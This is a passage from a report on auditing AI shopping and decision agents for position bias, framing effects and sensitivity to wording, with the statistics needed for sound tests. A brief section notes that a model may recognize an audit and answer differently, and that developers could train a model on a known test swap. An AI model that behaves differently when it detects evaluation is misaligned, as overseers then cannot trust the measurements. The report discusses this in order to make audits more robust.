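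Huang and colleagues found that the effect of a debiasing instruction also depends on the type of choice. Without one, GPT-4o mini, Llama and Qwen picked the first answer to opinion questions about 78% of the time, compared with 37% expected by chance. Adding the instruction raised their score for ignoring position by 40.5%. But when the models compared two pieces of text, a similar instruction had almost no effect on position bias, and on judgment tasks it lowered accuracy by 4.4%. Shopping is closer to the comparison task, and the shopping agents Allouah and colleagues tested also kept most of their position bias when told to ignore position. Developers should test an instruction on the agent's actual task.

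### Rewriting the options in a standard form

A developer can remove the frame by rewriting the options in a standard form before the model reads them, or can instruct the model to correct for the frame itself. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* compared these two approaches in October 2026, using 32 scenarios, four probabilities of success and three models: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the startup scenario, the standard form would state both the 60% chance of a positive outcome and the 40% chance of not getting one. The other approach was to tell the model to work out both probabilities and base its advice on them.

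| Condition | Advice changed between gain and loss wording | Extra risk rating under loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversational prompt | 34.2% | 0.36 |
| Instruction to look past the wording | 22.8% | 0.15 |
| Both probabilities in a standard form | 6.7% | −0.01 |

The last rate is about the same as the 7.1% for repeats of an identical prompt, as we would expect, because after the rewriting both prompts contain the same information in the same form. The result shows that the models don't need to handle framing themselves if something else converts the wording correctly, but it isn't evidence that they learned to do so.

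The conversion was easy here because the researchers had written the scenarios and knew the probabilities. A deployed agent would need a program or a second model to extract them from whatever a user or seller wrote, and any error would affect every later step. For example, if the converter read "lose $1" and assumed a starting sum that nobody had mentioned, it would make two different gambles look the same. The researchers also warn that consistent advice can still be bad.

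A developer could go further and convert every menu to one fixed table, with the same fields, units and labels. A seller could then no longer influence the agent with colors, fonts or badges that the table leaves out. But the choice of format can also affect the agent's decisions. In the earlier comparison of formats, Buchanan and Foster's estimates implied that Ministral would lean toward the safer of two portfolios when it read sentences and toward the riskier one when it read the field list. An agent that always used one of these formats would be consistent, but the developer would still have to determine which one fits the client.

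A fixed table also needs an order. Sorting by name would reward sellers who choose names near the start of the alphabet, and sorting by price would give the cheapest or most expensive product the favored position. Random order treats sellers equally on average, but each choice is still subject to position bias.

### Averaging over orders

To remove that bias from individual choices, the agent can consider the options in more than one order and combine the results. With two options, it can make its choice with the mirror correction that Buchanan and Foster use for measurement, which cancels the advantage of being listed first.

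The method is exact only if the agent has access to logits. With a single answer in each order, the agent learns only whether the answers agree. When they don't, it needs another rule, such as asking the user or tossing a coin. Disagreement would be common in close choices, where Buchanan and Foster's open-weight models often chose by position.

Running the model on every order of the options takes two runs for two options, six for three, and 40,320 for eight. Rotating the list so that each option appears in each position once takes only eight runs for eight options. But rotation leaves most options next to the same neighbors, so it won't fully correct for an option that looks better because it follows a bad one.

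Averaging over orders doesn't remove effects of presentation that stay the same in every order, such as a yellow frame around a product or the wording of an outcome as a loss. If the first option is always labeled A and the second B, averaging removes the combined advantage of being first and being called A, which is enough for a choice between two options. Averaging also requires the agent to collect all the options before choosing, so it doesn't help an agent that accepts the first proposal in a negotiation.

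### Differences that should still matter

A model can pass any test of invariance by ignoring its input. If it gave every option the same probability, it would have no position bias, framing effect or circular preferences, but it would be useless. Tests of consistency therefore need to be paired with tests in which the right choice changes. Buchanan and Foster's tuned models passed a basic test of this second kind, since they still favored the portfolio with both a higher return and a lower risk every time.

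The tuned models may still be too rigid in other ways, because their attitude to risk is now part of their weights and the training menus contained no information about the investor. If a client adds that she will need the money next year, the near-neutral version should become more cautious, but it may keep choosing the riskier portfolio in the earlier example 87% of the time. Buchanan and Foster did not test whether the tuned models could still respond to such information.

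VALIGN has a similar weakness. It removes directions associated with urgent wording, but in medicine urgency is often a fact about the patient. Even so, VALIGN raised accuracy by 0.2 to 8.2 percentage points on emergency medical cases with known answers. On personal dilemmas, it lowered accuracy by 4.9 to 14.3 points for Llama, depending on the framing, and by 18.8 points for Mistral when the story stressed particular values, but raised Qwen's accuracy by up to 16.5 points. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the method can pull a model toward its own values when the task requires it to weigh obligations.

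Standard forms and order averaging can also discard useful information. An agent that averages over orders ignores how a list is ranked, whether a trusted doctor ranked it or a seller paid for the ranking. In a coordination game, it also can't use the first option listed to coordinate with other players. A developer can limit this loss by applying these methods only to displays that the principal has no reason to trust.

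The remedy is to train on pairs of prompts that look almost the same but call for different choices. Changing the probability in the running example creates such a pair. With an 80% chance of $4, the gamble is worth $3.20 on average, so an agent that maximizes expected payoff should choose it over the sure $3. If the chance drops to 70%, the gamble is worth $2.80, and the agent should take the $3.

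## How could an agent's invariance be audited?

An auditor can test an agent's invariance by showing it the same sets of options in many presentations and measuring how much its choices change. An ordinary benchmark is a poor substitute because it counts right answers, and an agent can get every clear question right even if page layout determines its choices between options of similar value.

### Choosing the changes and the menus

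The auditor first lists the changes that should make no difference to the agent's principal. For a shopping agent, the list might include the order of the products, the letters that label them, background colors, and whether the details appear in a table or a paragraph. It should not include a ranking by an adviser whom the principal trusts, since the agent may have good reason to follow it. The auditor should fix the list before testing, because it would otherwise be easy to excuse a bad result by deciding afterwards that the change carried information.

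The next step is to verify that each change preserves the payoffs. A program can do this by converting every version to the standard form described earlier and rejecting any that differs from the original, such as the loss version that leaves out the $4 endowment. *Agent Step Value* (2026) instead keeps the original text in every prompt and adds only material derived from it, such as a quotation, so the addition can't give the model new information about the right answer. This method can test the effect of repetition or emphasis, but not of replacing a sentence with a table. A generated summary is riskier than a quotation because it may contain claims that the original doesn't support.

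The menus should include clear choices, close choices and a sample from the agent's real work. To find close choices, the auditor can raise the price of the preferred product until the agent picks it about half the time. The report should give separate results for each kind of menu, because a large share of clear choices can make any agent look consistent.

### Separating order, labels and payoffs

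Order and label need the four layouts described earlier, with each option in each position and under each label. *ReplayLens* (2026), which tests how agents use records of past outcomes, has a set of interventions that would also work for menus:

| What the auditor changes | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Moves each option to a new position, with its label and payoffs | Choose the same option |
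| Renames the options everywhere | Choose the same option under its new name |
| Swaps the payoffs but leaves the names and positions alone | Follow the payoffs |

The last row tests whether the agent used the payoffs at all. Suppose action A has a past score of 0.9 and action B has 0.1. An agent that goes by the scores picks A, and it should pick B when the scores are swapped. An agent that always buys the same brand would pass the first two tests but fail this one.

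The audit also needs the two baselines described earlier, repeats of an identical prompt and neutral paraphrases. It has to compare answers the same way in these baselines as it does across frames. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* collected three answers per frame and compared single answers both within a frame and across the nine possible gain–loss pairs. Comparing single answers within frames but majority votes across them would have given the two rates different amounts of noise.

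The audit should report the agent's performance under the worst presentation as well as its average. Suppose an agent picks the better product 95% of the time under nine page layouts and 55% of the time under a tenth. The average is 91%, but a seller who controls the page can use the tenth layout every time.

### An example: TypedBench

*Typedbench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in October, reports results across wordings. It covers decision models such as Jev, which return a probability for each permitted answer without writing text. A program generates each item and computes the right answer from a rule. In one task, the model gives a customer's support ticket a priority from 0 to 4. The ticket gets up to two points for urgency, one if the customer is angry and one if the customer has gold or enterprise status.

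The researchers stated this rule in one standard wording and five paraphrases, all written before the test. These are the results for Jev and for two sizes of Kev, an open-weight alternative. The last column shows how much the probabilities changed between wordings, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

| Model | Median accuracy | Lowest and highest | Top answer changed between wordings | Shift in probabilities |
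|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 87% | 71% to 95% | 21% | 0.105 |
| Kev 9B | 57% | 48% to 66% | 34% | 0.048 |
| Kev 0.8B | 28% | 24% to 36% | 35% | 0.007 |

A buyer who saw only Jev's median would not know that a fair restatement of the rule could cut its accuracy to 71%. On an easier question, about the urgency of a phishing email, Jev scored 100% under every wording, so an audit that used only that question would have missed this sensitivity to wording.

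The smallest model changed its top answer most often, even though its probabilities hardly moved. No answer was clearly more probable than the others, so tiny shifts changed which one came top. Jev's probabilities moved much further. An audit that reported only the flip rate would therefore wrongly rank the smallest model as more sensitive to wording than Jev.

Sharma and colleagues also wrote misleading versions, including one that adds "Most tickets are routine, so 1 is the typical answer." They rightly report these separately, because the hint adds a claim that the original doesn't contain. The lowest score depends on how many wordings an auditor tries, since an extra wording can lower it but never raise it. The lowest scores from two audits are therefore comparable only if both audits used the same set of wordings.

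Most delegated choices have no right answer to score against. For those, an auditor can report how often the agent picks a given option, again with the median, lowest and highest rates across presentations.

### How many menus does an audit need?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two models on the same questions. It works equally well for one model under two presentations:

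n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K) / δ²

Here n is the number of menus and δ is the smallest average shift the auditor wants to detect. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of size δ. With these values, the first factor is about 7.85. K is the number of answers per menu under each presentation, σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of single answers, and ω² measures how much the true shift varies from menu to menu.

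Suppose the auditor wants to detect a shift from 50% to 55%, takes one answer per menu and expects the same shift on every menu, so that ω² is zero. An option chosen half the time has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the variance at 55% is nearly the same, so the two sum to about 0.5. The audit then needs 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 1,570 independent decisions per presentation. Detecting a 10-point shift would take about 390, and a 2-point shift about 9,800.

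It is tempting to get those decisions by asking about a few menus many times. That works only if every menu responds in the same way. Suppose instead that the shift averages 5 points but has a standard deviation of 20 points across menus, with every menu starting at 50%. The formula gives these requirements:

| Answers per menu under each presentation | Menus | Total answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,560 | 3,120 |
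| 10 | 270 | 5,400 |
| 100 | 140 | 28,000 |
| Exact probabilities from logits | 126 | 252 |

Repeating a menu reduces the noise in its result but doesn't show what the agent does on other menus. This audit needs 126 different menus even if the probabilities for each one are exact. Testing a single menu thousands of times would measure its shift precisely, but that shift could easily be 25 points or −15, since both are one standard deviation from the average across menus.

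Menus that share a template aren't fully independent either. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if every question were independent. Making 1,570 menus by changing the numbers in 15 stories may provide little more evidence than 15 menus would.

In one TypedBench test with 3,000 phishing and legitimate emails, decisions based on Jev's full probabilities led to greater losses than decisions based on its top answer. The difference was statistically significant when the researchers resampled individual emails, but not when they resampled whole templates, because the difference came from a single template.

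The benchmark's test of option order has a similar weakness. Jev chose the first of six options 17.9% of the time, compared with the 16.7% expected by chance, and the reported probability of such an uneven pattern was below one in 100 million. But the task, assigning tickets to departments, was so easy that Jev nearly always chose the correct option wherever it appeared. With 500 tickets in three random orders, there were 1,500 random placements. The correct option could come first in 17.9% of those by luck, and repeating the tickets under several wordings would make the same luck look like overwhelming evidence of an order effect. The Kev models, which were also nearly always right, chose the first option at almost the same rate, 17.7% to 18.0%. Comparing each ticket's answers across orders would be a better test.

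An audit should run the agent at the temperature it uses in deployment. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, unless the lower temperature is the one under study, because doing so changes the model's behavior. A model that chooses one of two options 51% of the time at a temperature of 1 will choose it every time at zero.

### False alarms and false reassurance

If an auditor tests 20 harmless changes at the 5% level and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Holm's method corrects for this by sorting the p-values and comparing the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The software library described in *evalci* (2026) applies this correction, or a more lenient one, to all the comparisons a user runs, so the user can't correct only for the few they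 report.

At the stricter threshold of 0.05/20, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point shift requires about 3,000 menus per presentation instead of 1,570.

Reporting the worst case creates a related problem, because the largest of many noisy estimates is usually an overestimate. With 1,570 menus per presentation, the largest of 20 measured shifts would typically be nearly 4 points even if no change in presentation had an effect. The auditor should therefore measure the worst presentation again on new menus before reporting the size of its shift.

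Certifying invariance requires a margin, like the 10-point one described earlier. With a 5-point margin, the whole confidence interval for the shift must lie within 5 points of zero. If the true shift is zero, testing about 2,100 menus per presentation gives an 80% chance that a 95% interval will meet this requirement.

These numbers are affordable when each choice is a single word. Sharma and colleagues ran about 46,000 calls to two language models for roughly $1. Testing an agent that reads several web pages before each purchase costs far more, so its auditor may be able to afford only enough trials to detect larger shifts.

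### With logits and without them

Logits can show changes in a strong preference that twenty sampled answers would usually miss. If a model's probability of choosing one product falls from 99.9% to 99%, the logit gap shrinks by about 2.3, which would be enough to change which answer is more likely in a closer choice.

An auditor can sometimes see this without the model's weights, because some providers return the probabilities of the first token. Buchanan and Foster needed only one query per menu for some of their tests of Google's closed model. The auditor may have to add up the probabilities of several tokens, because many models have separate tokens for "A" with and without a leading space.

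First-token probabilities are much less useful for an agent that reasons or browses before it chooses. Its choice depends on the text it has written and the pages it has opened, which may differ between runs. Even with full access to the weights, an auditor has to repeat whole runs and count the choices. The auditor could still use logits to find where in a run the presentation begins to affect the agent.

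### Could the agent recognize the test?

A model may answer a familiar test, such as the disease problem, from memory. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, warns that its answers may then reflect recognition of the item rather than the trait the test is supposed to measure. In Bose's experiments, gpt-oss-120B showed almost no framing effect unless the prompt named the effect, so a model's answers may also depend on what it can infer about the test's purpose.

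New menus with unfamiliar numbers, like the items that TypedBench generates, reduce the first risk, but a model may still recognize a bare choice between A and B as an experiment. An auditor could present the same payoffs on a realistic shopping page and compare the results, although any difference might come from the page rather than from the model recognizing a test. A better comparison would place audit menus among the agent's ordinary tasks, with the same prompts and tools. The two versions of a menu should also appear in separate sessions, since an agent that saw them together could work out what the auditor was testing.

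Developers might also recognize the test. If they know that an audit swaps two options labeled A and B, they can train a model on exactly that swap. The auditor should therefore keep some menus and some types of change private, and replace them after publishing the results.

### When does an audit expire?

An audit describes one version of a model on the dates of the test. Google retired Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview and replaced it with the official release while Allouah and colleagues were working on *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, first released in August 2025, and they repeated part of their experiment in the same mock store. With the preview, a product's odds of selection were about 7% higher in the bottom row of the page than in the top row, but with the official release they were 80% higher in the top row. The most popular toilet paper changed from Cottonelle to Angel Soft, and one Fitbit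 watch's share fell by 25 percentage points.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. The researchers ran their main experiment in early August and again in late September 2025. They found no significant change in Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, but for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the top row's advantage grew from 41% higher odds to 93% higher odds.

A small, regular test can show when a full audit is due. Sharma and colleagues ran 200 fixed items at the start of each session with Jev, and their rule was never to combine results from before and after a detected change. A check of this size works best when the model returns probabilities, because with one sampled answer per menu, 200 menus would reliably detect only shifts of about 14 points or more. A new system prompt or page design can also change an agent's choices, so the company that deploys the agent should repeat the audit after its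 own updates as well as the developer's.

### What official bodies ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published guidance on several parts of such an audit. Its February 2026 *New Report* distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The same distinction applies to repeating a menu and testing new menus. The report also describes statistical models that separate differences between questions from inconsistent answers to the same question.

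NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes a second NIST document, a draft of voluntary practices for running automated benchmarks, which was open for public comment until March 31, 2026. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft discusses sensitivity to prompts and notes that high-stakes assessments may focus on worst-case behavior. The Princeton researchers, who had tested 14 models, replied that this sensitivity was more pervasive than the draft suggested. Agents often coped with technical failures but went wrong when someone reworded an instruction. The researchers recommended running each task several times, as they had done with five runs, and also rephrasing prompts, reordering data fields and reporting the worst outcomes. These steps would cover much of an invariance audit, though the comment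 is mainly about whether agents complete tasks correctly, not which of two acceptable options they choose.

NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on the website of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, excludes evaluations of agents from its scope. It notes that many of its practices still apply to them and refers readers to the NIST draft and other sources for the additional problems agents raise.

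In March 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* for businesses that use agents to recommend products or process refunds. Digital Watch's *UK's CMA sets AI consumer law guidance* reports that businesses remain legally responsible for what their agents do, and should train and test them to respect refund rights and contract terms and to give accurate product information. The law firm TLT's *Agentic AI CMA publishes guidance on consumer law and DMCCA risks* connects this to the CMA's longstanding work on online choice architecture, and says the CMA is likely to be concerned about agents that pressure or mislead consumers into acting against their economic interests.

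That concern is about a business's agent influencing a customer. An invariance audit also has to cover a seller's page influencing the customer's own agent. Such a page can cost the customer money without containing a false statement or pressuring any person, as when the store listed the more expensive headphones first.

The NIST and CMA documents don't establish what EU or US law requires, or what developers test before releasing a model. Allouah and colleagues propose that developers publish dashboards showing each model's position biases and its responses to price, ratings and badges, measured on standard pages. If developers updated the dashboards with every release, a company could check whether a new version favored a different part of the page before letting it spend customers' money.
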